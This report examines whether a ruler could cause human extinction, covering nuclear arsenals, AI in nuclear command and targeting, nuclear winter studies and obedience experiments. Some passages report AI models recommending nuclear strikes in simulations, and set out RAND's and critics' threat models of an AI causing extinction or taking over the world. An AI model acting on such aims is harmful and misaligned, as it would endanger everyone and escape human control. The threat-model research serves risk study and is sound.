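Pre-delegation spreads the authority to launch nuclear weapons among more people, so it does little to help a ruler start a war. But with more officers able to launch, one who is confused or frightened might act alone, as in the unilateralist's curse. Perimetr needs very few people to comply, but a ruler couldn't use it to attack unless nuclear weapons had already exploded on Russian soil.

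### Arsenals after New START

Kristensen and Korda estimate that the nine states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, including 9,745 in military stockpiles for possible use. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. The total is still falling because the United States and Russia are dismantling old weapons. Kristensen and Korda's estimate of usable warheads rose by about 130 in a year, partly because they revised their figure for Russia.

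New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Russia had offered to keep the treaty's main limits for a time, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (Kommersant, 2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman was still saying that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

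On 19 November Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date and made no commitment on arsenals (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). China has long resisted formal negotiations because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit* (Cole, 2026) quotes an analyst who thought China had done well to avoid committing to three-way talks.

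The end of the treaty affects the means available to rulers more than the compliance chain. In January 2026 the United States had about 1,670 long-range warheads deployed and about 1,830 more in storage. It could roughly double the number deployed without building new ones, although loading them would take time. Without the treaty's data exchanges, it is also harder for each side to know what the other has.

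Other governments have loosened their limits or become more secretive. Russia's nuclear doctrine of November 2024 appears to widen the circumstances in which Russia might use nuclear weapons. Britain raised its warhead ceiling from 225 to 260 in 2021 and stopped publishing details of its arsenal. President Macron announced in March 2026 that France would build more warheads and no longer say how many it has.

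### Less time to refuse

China and India traditionally stored their warheads apart from their missiles. Before either country could launch, people had to bring the two together, and any of them could delay the work. Both countries may now be giving up this safeguard for part of their forces, especially on submarines, where a crew can't collect a warhead from a depot. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China may have deployed up to 34 of its 620 warheads with operational forces, and India about 12 of its 190.

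The US Department of Defense believes that China is also preparing to launch missiles on warning of an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and get a warning to a command centre within three or four minutes. China repeated in November 2025 that it would never use nuclear weapons first. But a launch on warning could start a nuclear war if the warning were false, and it would leave officers very little time to ask questions.

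Missiles that carry several warheads increase the time pressure. One such missile can destroy missiles in as many as ten silos, so a government that expects an attack has a reason to fire first.

These changes shorten the compliance chain by removing people or the time they would need to object. Submarines, sealed missile canisters and faster warning are enough to produce them without AI.

### What AI does in nuclear command

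Kristensen and Korda report that AI already contributes to many nuclear command and communication systems. Analysts assume that it mostly does supporting work, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance, running training simulators and monitoring nuclear forces. They don't think it has a significant role in launch authority, targeting or advice during a crisis. Government secrecy makes this hard to check.

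At least four nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France have committed to human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use them. China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that people should control their use. The US Congress wrote a similar principle into its defence act for 2025, under which carrying out a president's nuclear order should require positive human action. In February 2026 a senior US defence official told The Washington Post that the department was not considering any policy to let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

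The Western pledge is broader than the agreement between Xi and Biden because it includes the word "informing". Software that interprets radar data or ranks the options can still mislead a leader who makes the final decision. This is a serious concern because AI models have recommended nuclear strikes in some simulated crises. The UN General Assembly has adopted its first resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, but none of these promises includes inspections.

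The pledges also don't address the problem raised by the argument about rulers, because they would stop a machine from starting a war but don't set a minimum number of people who must agree to one. If a president gave the order, a single officer pressed the button and software did everything in between, a human would still be in control, so the pledges would allow it.

### Maven and the war with Iran

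Governments rely on AI much more openly in conventional war. Maven, a system from the American company Palantir, combines information from satellites, drones and other sources to help commanders find and choose targets. The US military used it in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. It helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

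One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports that cite American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so nobody outside the government can yet establish what went wrong.

Maven reportedly ran on Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision about each strike. He didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the attack on the school.

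If Amodei is right about the final decision, humans still commanded the strikes in Iran, but the work went faster. The people who gave the orders still had to want the targets destroyed, and pilots and missile crews still had to act. But human approval is a weaker check when targets arrive this quickly. If ten officers shared the work equally and did nothing else for 24 hours, each would have about 14 minutes per target. A single officer would have less than a minute and a half, which is hardly enough time to find out that a building on an old map is now a school.

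There is also some evidence that Maven reduces the number of people involved in targeting. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reported that an American army corps using Maven in exercises needed about 20 people for targeting work that had taken some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is the clearest case so far of AI shortening part of a compliance chain. Intelligence analysts cannot veto a strike, but they can notice mistakes, warn their superiors or leak to the press. Maven does not replace the people who fire the weapons, and a ruler who wanted to commit mass murder would still need them.

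### Anthropic and the Department of War

Using AI can also add someone who might refuse, namely the company that supplies it. Shortly before the war with Iran, Anthropic was in a dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. According to The Washington Post, a disagreement about a hypothetical nuclear attack made the dispute worse.

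At the end of February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Anthropic went to court, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case.

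An army that relies only on its own soldiers doesn't need a software company's permission, so buying AI from a private supplier added another party that had to comply. But the department could turn to another supplier, just as a ruler can replace an officer who refuses. The government's response also gives the next company more to lose by refusing.

Replacing a supplier takes time, however. Claude was reportedly still running in Maven when the war began, a day after the president's order. This delay gives a supplier some bargaining power, but a company may also be unable to withdraw its model from a war it objects to. The dispute was about surveillance and autonomous weapons, so it is weak evidence of whether any company would obey an order to kill civilians on a large scale.

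### Surveillance and protest

The best evidence on AI and political control comes from China. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, matched records of protests with local police purchases of facial-recognition AI. Police bought more of it after unrest in their area. To test whether the technology curbed protests, the researchers used the weather, since people are more likely to protest on a fine day. Good weather increased unrest less in places where police had bought more of the technology.

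This design is much stronger than simply comparing places with many and few cameras, because local officials don't control the weather. It still can't fully separate the effect of the software from that of the other policing that came with it. And because the study measures unrest, it can't show whether people became more content or only more afraid.

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2021) compared Chinese counties before and after they installed digital surveillance systems. Arrests of political activists and spending on public security rose, while local governments provided fewer public goods. Once officials knew who their most determined opponents were, they had less need to win over everyone else. Not all of these systems were AI, but they give some idea of what governments do when they can identify opponents more easily.

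Surveillance made these governments' existing police more effective and citizens less able to resist, but the rise in security spending suggests that it did not let them manage with fewer enforcers. More effective police and weaker resistance would help a ruler during a long campaign of killing, when strikes and protests have time to spread, but would make almost no difference to a nuclear launch, which takes minutes.

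Surveillance has limits even in China. In November 2022, crowds in several cities protested against COVID-19 restrictions despite the surveillance cameras. Police then used phone data to trace some of the protesters. The government abandoned most of the restrictions within weeks.

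## Physical and biological studies of whether everyone could be killed

Even a ruler with the will, the means and obedient helpers would fail to cause extinction if the harm did not reach everyone. Scientists don't need to know anything about the ruler to study whether it would. Most of their research is about nuclear war. The explosions would kill only a minority of humanity, and the main threat to everyone else would be hunger.

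### From burning cities to famine

Nuclear winter is the cooling and crop failure that would follow if burning cities sent enough soot into the upper atmosphere. It depends on a chain of events:

1. Targets: commanders aim many weapons at cities and industrial areas, which contain far more fuel than missile fields do.
2. Fires: heat and blast set each city alight. Where there is enough fuel, the fires may merge into a firestorm, which draws in its own winds and drives smoke upwards.
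3. Soot: rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere. Soot that rises above the weather, into the stratosphere, can stay there for years and spread around the world.
4. Cooling: the soot absorbs sunlight before it gets to the ground. Land begins to cool within weeks, and less rain falls.
5. Crop loss: plants get too little warmth, light and water, and growing seasons shorten.
6. Famine: people eat the stored food, which would last the world less than a year, and then starve if nobody can grow or import enough.

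The best-known estimate of famine after a nuclear war comes from Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues (2022). They fed six amounts of soot into linked models of the climate, crops and fisheries. Five of the amounts come from wars between India and Pakistan, and the sixth from a war in which the United States and its allies fight Russia, with some attacks on China.

| Weapons used on cities | Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food by the end of the second year |
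|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the largest war, the average temperature over farmland falls by almost 15°C, and calories from the main crops fall by about 90% in the third and fourth years. In most countries, less than a quarter of the population survives to the end of the second year.

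Xia and colleagues assumed that all international food trade stops, that farmers don't switch to hardier crops, and that nobody makes food in new ways. They also assumed that each country gives people half of the grain it now feeds to animals, and shares out its food to keep as many people as possible alive while the rest get nothing. The assumptions about trade and farming raise the estimated death toll. Including radioactive contamination and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which the model leaves out, would raise it further.

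The study used the 2010 world population of 6.7 billion. Even if the deaths from starvation and from the explosions don't overlap, about a billion people would be left after the largest war. Australia does best in the model because its wheat grows about as well as before or better, and New Zealand also suffers less than most countries. Both would probably have to deal with many refugees.

A global catastrophe would take far fewer weapons. In the second scenario, a war fought with 250 small warheads, less than 3% of today's military stockpiles, kills about 15% of the world's population. That is roughly Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation.

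The estimates also bear on whether a ruler would start such a war. Some scientists call the climatic effects "self-assured destruction", because even an attacker whose victim never fired back might starve. In the largest war, the food supply falls by about 99% in both the United States and Russia. But in the largest war between India and Pakistan, it falls by 89% in Russia, 82% in China and 79% in the United States, while in India and Pakistan it falls by less than 20%, leaving aside the damage from the bombs. An Indian or Pakistani leader would therefore have much less to fear from the climate than people in countries that stayed out of the war.

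### Would the soot rise high enough?

Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, published the main opposing study in 2018. They simulated the fires instead of assuming how much soot would rise. They modelled a war with 100 bombs of 15 kilotons, the same size as the smallest war in the table. The fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but the great majority of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where rain soon removes it. In the simulation, the world cooled much less than in earlier studies, and there was no nuclear winter.

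The Los Alamos team also ran their climate model with five million tonnes of soot placed high in the atmosphere from the start, and found about as much cooling as Robock's group had. So the two groups largely agree about what soot in the stratosphere would do, but disagree about how much would get there.

Robock's group replied that the district Reisner had simulated contained too little fuel to represent a crowded South Asian city. Jehn (2026), in *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and the Food System*, adds that outsiders can't easily obtain the laboratory's data and code, so they can't repeat its calculations. The pessimistic studies have weaknesses too, since a few researchers produced most of them and many reuse the same climate simulations. According to Jehn, estimates of how well modern cities would burn imply anything from "nuclear winter is impossible" to "nuclear winter is guaranteed".

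After large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020, sunlight heated the smoke and lifted it high into the stratosphere, where it stayed for months. This makes it more believable that soot from burning cities could rise the same way. The evidence is only partial, because the forest fires sent up at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest nuclear scenario, and trees burn differently from buildings.

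Scientists mostly divide over nuclear winter according to who employs them. Ross (2025) recounts in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that university and civilian government scientists have warned of severe cooling since the 1980s, while weapons laboratory scientists have doubted it. Ross argues that the laboratories benefit from a strategy that treats a nuclear first strike as a real option, and that nuclear winter would undermine this strategy. This is a good reason to have others check the laboratories' results, but it doesn't show that the results are wrong. Ross also accepts that much about the fires a nuclear war would start remains unknown.

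### The National Academies' review

The US Congress asked for an independent review of the whole subject, which appeared as the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The agency that runs the weapons laboratories paid for it, though the committee also included university climate scientists. The committee did no modelling of its own, left out radioactive fallout, and did not say whether Robock's group or the laboratories were right. It did set out how much scientists know about each step:

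- Targets: some earlier studies assumed that a country would fire its whole arsenal, but about half is more plausible. A military strategy would probably favour targets outside cities. The committee's largest scenario has 2,000 warheads.
- Fires: researchers know little about how much fuel modern cities contain, how rubble burns, or how well firefighters would cope.
- Soot: the amount and type of soot are very uncertain, and so is how much of it rain would remove. Reasonable assumptions can give vastly different results for the same war.
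- Cooling: scientists understand this step best. Beyond a certain amount of smoke, adding more has less and less effect on sunlight.
- Crops and ecosystems: most research concerns slow warming, so models may give poor answers about sudden cooling. Cold northern regions would suffer most, while plants in some dry regions might even grow better.
- Famine and society: the outcome depends heavily on how governments, markets and frightened people behave, which nobody can predict well.

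The National Academies stress that these uncertainties build up along the chain. Suppose, for example, that the best estimate of soot in the stratosphere is 40 million tonnes, found by multiplying the fuel burned, the share of it that turns into soot and the share of the soot that rises high enough. If each of these three could be half or twice its best estimate, the true figure could lie anywhere from 5 million tonnes, the amount for the smallest war in the table, to 320 million tonnes, twice the amount for the largest.

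The review therefore doesn't justify confidence either way about whether nuclear winter would happen. It lowers the odds of the largest scenario, 4,400 warheads on cities, because the committee's largest exchange used fewer than half as many warheads, and many of those would hit other targets. But a ruler trying to kill as many people as possible would not follow an ordinary military strategy and could choose the cities that would burn most.

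At the study's launch, the committee advised researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes", according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. This advice makes sense for most government planning but is less helpful for judging extinction risk, which depends on the extreme cases.

### Growing food under a darkened sky

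Many of the deaths that Xia and colleagues estimate seem to result from how people would respond. With 47 million tonnes of soot, 2.5 billion people would starve if trade stopped. Yet the world would still produce enough food for everyone if people ate all the crops now fed to livestock, wasted nothing at home and shared the food evenly worldwide. With 150 million tonnes, these measures would not be enough without new sources of food.

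Later research has looked for those sources. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which helped Jehn write the review, studies foods that people could produce with little sunlight or warmth, including seaweed, greenhouse crops and protein from microbes grown in tanks. Another idea is to move crops that fail in their usual regions, such as potatoes or wheat, nearer the equator, where the weather would have become more suitable for them. Blouin and colleagues (2025) estimated that moving crops could replace a substantial part of the lost harvest.

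Rivers and colleagues (2024) combined continued trade with fast, large-scale changes of this kind, and concluded that the world could prevent many, perhaps all, of the famine deaths. Jehn sees nothing in physics or present technology that rules this out. The difficulty would be organising these measures within months of a war that had destroyed ports, factories and governments.

There is little reason to expect countries to keep trading after a nuclear war. Exporters restricted sales during the rice crisis of 2007 and 2008, which was a far smaller shock. Research by Jehn and colleagues found that even a smaller nuclear war would badly disrupt the food trade. Shortages of fertiliser and pesticides could cut harvests by up to 70%, and part of that loss would add to the losses from cold. Deeper frost could also break water pipes across much of the northern hemisphere.

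How well crops would grow is also unknown, because nobody has calibrated crop models for such dim light. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University and ALLFED are growing plants in chambers that imitate it, but have not finished. For now, the estimates range from 5.3 billion deaths if the world hardly adapts to few or no famine deaths if it adapts extremely well. The actual toll would probably fall between them. Under either estimate, some people would still have food, so starvation alone looks very unlikely to kill everyone.

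### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, the research organisation where Kahn once worked, tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. Their report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025), considers only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would want to. It defines extinction as the death of every human.

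Vermeer describes the team's findings on nuclear war, disease and climate change in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team concluded that even detonating all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads would probably leave survivors. People live too far apart for the explosions to kill them all. Burning the most fuel-rich places on earth would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs did, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland with radiation.

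This last point only partly answers Szilard's 1950 warning, because it applies to existing arsenals and not to the specially built bombs he described, which no country is known to have made.

The findings on climate change were less reassuring. The team judged that people could survive ordinary warming from carbon dioxide, if necessary by moving towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and last for hundreds or thousands of years. Releasing a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, would make the whole earth uninhabitable. The warming would reach everyone, since nobody can move away from the atmosphere.

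A plot to make the planet uninhabitable by releasing gas would be hard to keep secret. Scientists in many countries measure the air, and in 2018 they reported an unexplained rise of about 13,000 tonnes a year in emissions of one banned gas. Others soon traced the rise largely to eastern China. The plot would need more than 10,000 times as much gas, and other governments would have years to notice and respond.

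### Disease and the last survivors

RAND considered disease a plausible but very difficult route to extinction. According to Scientific American, a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, a disease would have to kill about 99.99994% of people.

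That arithmetic is less reassuring if the survivors are scattered at random. A city of a million would have about 100 survivors, and most villages would have none. The survivors would have to find one another and learn to feed themselves. People who had isolated themselves would be much better placed, because whole communities would survive together, with their families, tools and skills.

The team thought somebody could probably design an attack that was close to 100% lethal and spread worldwide. The hard part of causing extinction by disease would be finding and killing people in the communities that would isolate themselves once they understood the danger. Public health measures would make that harder still. Another RAND team has studied how masks, air cleaning, early detection and sealed safe zones could protect essential workers in a catastrophic outbreak.

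The philosopher David Thorstad is more sceptical. In *Exaggerating the Risks*, a series on the blog Reflective Altruism, he argues that people who publish high estimates of the risk of extinction from engineered disease have offered little evidence for them. A claim this extreme needs a detailed case, not just evidence that a very bad pandemic is possible. Defenders of the estimates can reply that a detailed case might help an attacker. That is a good reason not to publish one, but it also means that outsiders can't check the estimates and should give them less weight than figures whose basis they can examine.

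Thorstad and RAND disagree less than they might seem to. RAND asked whether extinction by disease is possible, while Thorstad mainly doubts that it is likely. Such an extinction can be possible and still depend on so many unlikely steps that its probability is tiny.

### Could a ruler meet RAND's four conditions?

RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction, and would fail if it lacked any of them. The same test works for a head of state:

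| Condition | A nuclear-armed ruler today | What AI might add |
|---|---|---|
| An aim of extinction | No known case | Nothing, if it only does what the ruler asks |
| Control of the key physical systems | Yes for nuclear weapons, partly for laboratories and chemical plants | New weapons and automated factories |
| Human help and concealment | Some help and much secrecy, but not for killing everyone | Machines to replace helpers who might refuse or leak |
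| The ability to continue without people | No | Robots that can run and repair themselves |

Vermeer writes in Scientific American that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident. Even after society began to collapse, somebody or something would have to take further action to kill the survivors. A reckless ruler could start a war that killed billions without intending to, but would then have no reason to go on to kill the survivors.

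A head of state is closer than an AI to controlling the physical systems. Rulers of nuclear-armed states can already order a nuclear attack, the only one of RAND's three routes that it thought would probably not kill everyone. The other two would require new programmes, which a large state could afford and could place under military secrecy. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) quotes RAND's full report as finding it plausible that "a variety of human actors" could one day attack with a new pathogen. Rulers without advanced AI of their own may therefore gain the means for such an attack.

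Getting people to help is harder. A ruler can hide a project's purpose by giving each group of workers a small part of it, and many who help with a weapon will believe it is only for deterrence. But some people have to understand the whole plan, which would kill them and their children too, whereas soldiers in earlier mass killings expected to go home afterwards. Replacing people with AI could make the greatest difference here.

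No ruler comes close to meeting the last condition. A state stops working as its people die, since they run its power stations, drive its trucks and repair its machines. To continue the killing, the ruler would need robots that could also mine, manufacture and maintain themselves. Extinction would require the ruler to die too, so at the end the machines would be acting with no human in charge. What began as misuse would then closely resemble the rogue AI of the 2023 statement, even if the machines were still following the ruler's instructions.

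So a ruler today fully meets at most one of the four conditions, and only for the weapon least suited to killing everyone. AI could help with three of them. Judging by history, we have the least reason to expect the fourth, which is the aim of killing everyone.

### What if the ruler had unlimited time?

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce existential risks, thinks RAND asked the wrong question. People who take power by force rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. They show enough strength to make resistance look hopeless. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. Similarly, an AI, or a group of people using one, might take control of the world with relatively little killing and could then bring about extinction "by any means and over any timespan".

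The critique argues soundly that a weapon that leaves survivors is enough to kill everyone if nobody can stop the attacker from using it again. Control of the world would also make it easier to get helpers and hide preparations. The group adds that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI should limit itself to three known threats. This objection is stronger against RAND's conclusion about superintelligent AI than against its findings on present-day rulers, who have to use existing technology.

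Readers of the critique asked for a concrete example of how the killing would happen. Its defenders answered that a sovereign could order one part of the population to kill the rest, as in past genocides, or have a small group make weapons under a false pretext. But someone would then have to kill those who did the killing. A plan that relies on human helpers gets harder to complete towards the end, when the few people left can see what is coming. Using machines instead would remove this difficulty, which raises RAND's fourth condition again.

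After the Dutch surrender, Germany held the Netherlands for only five years before foreign armies drove it out. A world ruler would have no foreign enemies but could still face revolt, illness, old age or a successor with different aims. If the regime had a 1% chance each year of falling or changing course, it would have about an 82% chance of lasting 20 years, a 37% chance of lasting a century, and a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. A ruler who acted quickly might need only 20 years. A plan that takes centuries would require a regime far more stable than any in history. Some people fear that AI could provide that stability.

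Lasting control also weakens the motive to kill everyone, since a world ruler has no enemy to threaten and no war to lose. If the critique is right, extinction would be more feasible after a world takeover, but a human ruler would be no more likely to want it. The critique matters most for an AI with its own aims, which might have no use for people.

### Could a few thousand people recover?

If any of these disasters left only a small number of people, humanity might still die out later, because survivors could lose a harvest, catch a disease or have too few children. Humanity would go extinct only if every group of survivors died out. If each isolated group had a 90% chance of dying out, independently of the others, the chance of all of them dying out would be about 12% with 20 groups and about 0.5% with 50.

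The calculation depends on the groups being independent, as with a compliance chain. If the same cold, poisoned or overheated climate threatens all of them, having more groups helps much less. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review, notes that some natural catastrophes in the distant past might wipe out humans if they happened now. Those catastrophes changed conditions across the whole planet.

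Small populations can last. After rising seas cut Tasmania off from the Australian mainland, several thousand Aboriginal Tasmanians lived there in isolation for roughly 10,000 years, and a few hundred Polynesian settlers were probably enough to found the Māori population of New Zealand. But these people knew how to live from the land and sea around them. Most people today depend on shops, and on fuel and medicines from elsewhere, and many survivors of a sudden disaster would not have time to learn how to live that way.

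Islands would be among the best refuges from a nuclear winter. Studies that Jehn reviews suggest that New Zealand could feed itself with frost-resistant crops, and that islands in general could withstand many of the effects. But islands would also lose imported fuel and most medicines, so their farms might produce much less than the climate would allow. Survival there looks likely after a nuclear war, but islands would offer little safety from a ruler who could send machines to find the survivors, and none if the whole planet became too hot to live on.

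Even a successful recovery would be slow. If a population of 5,000 survivors grew by 1% a year, it would take about 1,400 years to reach eight billion. At 0.1% a year, which is still faster than the human population grew for most of prehistory, it would take about 14,000 years.

Population growth alone would not bring back industry, science or free government. Nuclear winter simulations usually stop after 15 or 20 years, so nobody knows much about the climate later generations would inherit. A disaster that left a few thousand people alive could therefore be an existential catastrophe if their descendants never rebuilt what was lost.

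## Experiments on whether people and AI systems obey harmful orders

There are too few well-documented cases of people refusing a ruler's orders to estimate how often people refuse, so researchers have tried to measure obedience directly. Because they can't give anyone a real order to kill, they use stand-ins such as fake electric shocks, imaginary wars and small bribes. The results are useful only to the extent that subjects respond to the stand-in as they would to a real order.

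### Milgram's electric shocks

In 1963 the psychologist Stanley Milgram published the best-known experiment on obedience. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes the set-up. Milgram recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 and brought them to Yale University one at a time. Each volunteer played a "teacher" and sat at a panel of 30 switches labelled from 15 to 450 volts. A hired "experimenter" told him to shock a "learner" in another room after every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used stock phrases such as "The experiment requires that you continue."

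Twenty-six of the 40 men (65%) went all the way to 450 volts. Milgram had described the experiment to 14 Yale psychology students beforehand, and on average they predicted that about 1% would.

Obedience varied widely when Milgram changed the arrangement. When the experimenter gave his instructions by telephone, only about a fifth of volunteers obeyed to the end. When two other "teachers", both actors, refused to go on, only four of 40 volunteers obeyed to the end. But when somebody else pressed the switches and the volunteer only helped with the questions, 37 of 40 stayed to the end. A compliance chain therefore can't use a single human refusal rate, because people refuse much more often after seeing others refuse and much less often when someone else does the harm.

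Ethics rules now prevent full repeats of Milgram's experiment. The American psychologist Jerry Burger ran a shortened version, published in 2009, that stopped at 150 volts, where the learner first demands to be let out. He found that 70% of volunteers were ready to continue, against 82.5% in Milgram's comparable version. Dariusz Doliński and colleagues reported in 2017 that 72 of 80 volunteers in Poland pressed the last of ten switches. Obedience doesn't seem to have collapsed since the 1960s, though neither study could show how many people would have reached 450 volts.

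Milgram's 65% obedience rate may be too high, because some volunteers suspected a trick. Gina Perry and colleagues reanalysed his records and found that people who believed the learner was in pain were more likely to stop. But the rate may be too low for soldiers, who risk prison if they disobey, whereas Milgram's volunteers could walk out without punishment.

Minow (2007), in *The Dilemma of the Superior Orders Defence*, concludes from this kind of research that ordinary soldiers are not well placed to prevent atrocities. Minow expects only small gains from training them and puts more weight on eliminating bad orders and changing how armies are organised. This advice is sensible for a government that wants to avoid atrocities, but it offers little protection when the head of the government gives the bad order.

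### Nuclear strikes in surveys

In 2015, the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked a sample of Americans to imagine a ground war against Iran. The United States could invade, which would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. The choice resembled the one American leaders faced over Japan in 1945.

About 56% preferred the bomb if it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48% if it would kill two million. Sagan and Valentino also asked whether people would approve if the government went ahead with the strike, regardless of their own preference. Nearly 60% said they would, at either death toll. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) also reports substantial support in its own versions of the experiment, even though the United States would eventually win the imaginary war without the bomb.

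Although the public has no role in the launch procedure, the officers who do are drawn from it. If more than half the country would approve of a strike, many officers will see the order as harsh but legitimate. Approval also rose when the government was said to have already made the decision, at least at the higher death toll, which suggests that some people would defer to a decision they would not have made themselves.

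### What American troops say they would do

In June 2025 the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty American troops. Its researchers describe the results in *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (Air Force Times, 2025). Only 9% said they would "obey any order". About 80% recognised a duty to disobey some orders, and 26%, without being prompted, gave harming civilians as an example of an order they would feel bound to refuse.

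Yet 69% said they would obey an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city. The share fell to 56% among troops who had first answered questions about unlawful orders. In a separate test, reminding troops that shooting civilians violates international law raised their willingness to disobey by eight percentage points. Many of these people seem to hold the principle sincerely but apply it only when reminded, and a real launch order would not come with questions about the law.

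The same laboratory got a different result that month when it surveyed 750 veterans and serving personnel. According to UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority*, 44% said they would take part in the nuclear bombing of a city, 42% said they would refuse and 14% chose "other". Some who chose "other" said their decision would depend on whether the enemy had used nuclear weapons first, or on whether they trusted the president's motives.

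Several things may help explain the large difference between 69% and 44%. Veterans no longer live under military discipline, and doubtful people could answer "other" instead of choosing to obey. The second survey was also running while Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. During those two weeks, support for letting the president alone decide on nuclear use fell by ten points, and it averaged 32% over the whole survey. Charli Carpenter, who directs the laboratory, thinks the taboo against nuclear weapons may be getting stronger.

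Both figures imply far more refusal than the 5% used in earlier examples, but even that much refusal might not stop a launch. In the earlier example of five missile capsules, where any two are enough to launch, if each officer independently had a 69% chance of obeying, the launch would go ahead about 78% of the time. With a 44% chance, it would still go ahead about a quarter of the time.

Saying one would disobey an order is also much easier than disobeying it. UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders* quotes Carpenter calling it "a murkier question" whether troops would really disobey. Milgram's students were badly wrong about how other people would behave under pressure, and there is little reason to think soldiers predict their own behaviour much better. Not all the respondents were launch officers either, and Harold Hering's case suggests that refusal is rarer among those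 who are.

Some resistance would take forms that yes-or-no surveys don't capture well. Troops talked about asking questions, creating diversions, going absent without leave or "becoming violently ill". Air Force Times also cites research by the criminologist Eva Whitehead, whose study of real cases found that when some soldiers disobey, others find it easier to do the same. Milgram saw the same effect when the actors playing teachers refused.

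### Cheating with human and machine helpers

The most direct comparison between human and machine obedience concerns cheating for small sums, which is much less serious than killing. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) used a game in which a person privately sees the result of a die roll and then reports it. The person earns one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two, and so on up to six. Anybody can cheat by reporting a higher number, and nobody will know which reports were false.

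In the first two studies, 597 and 801 people took part. Some reported ten rolls themselves, while others passed the job to a simple machine. The researchers varied how people instructed it:

- Rules: the person specified what the machine should report for each possible roll.
- Examples: the person chose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of past reports for the machine to learn from.
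- Goals: the person set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75% when they gave rules, about 50% when they gave examples, and about 15% when they set goals. Those who set goals could ask for cheating by turning a dial towards profit, without writing down a lie.

This matters for rulers because orders to commit atrocities have often been vague. A leader can tell a machine to "secure the province" and avoid thinking about how it will do so. But the study's participants were cheating a research budget out of a few cents, which is very far from mass murder. The study can show only that vague instructions make it easier to ask for something one knows is wrong.

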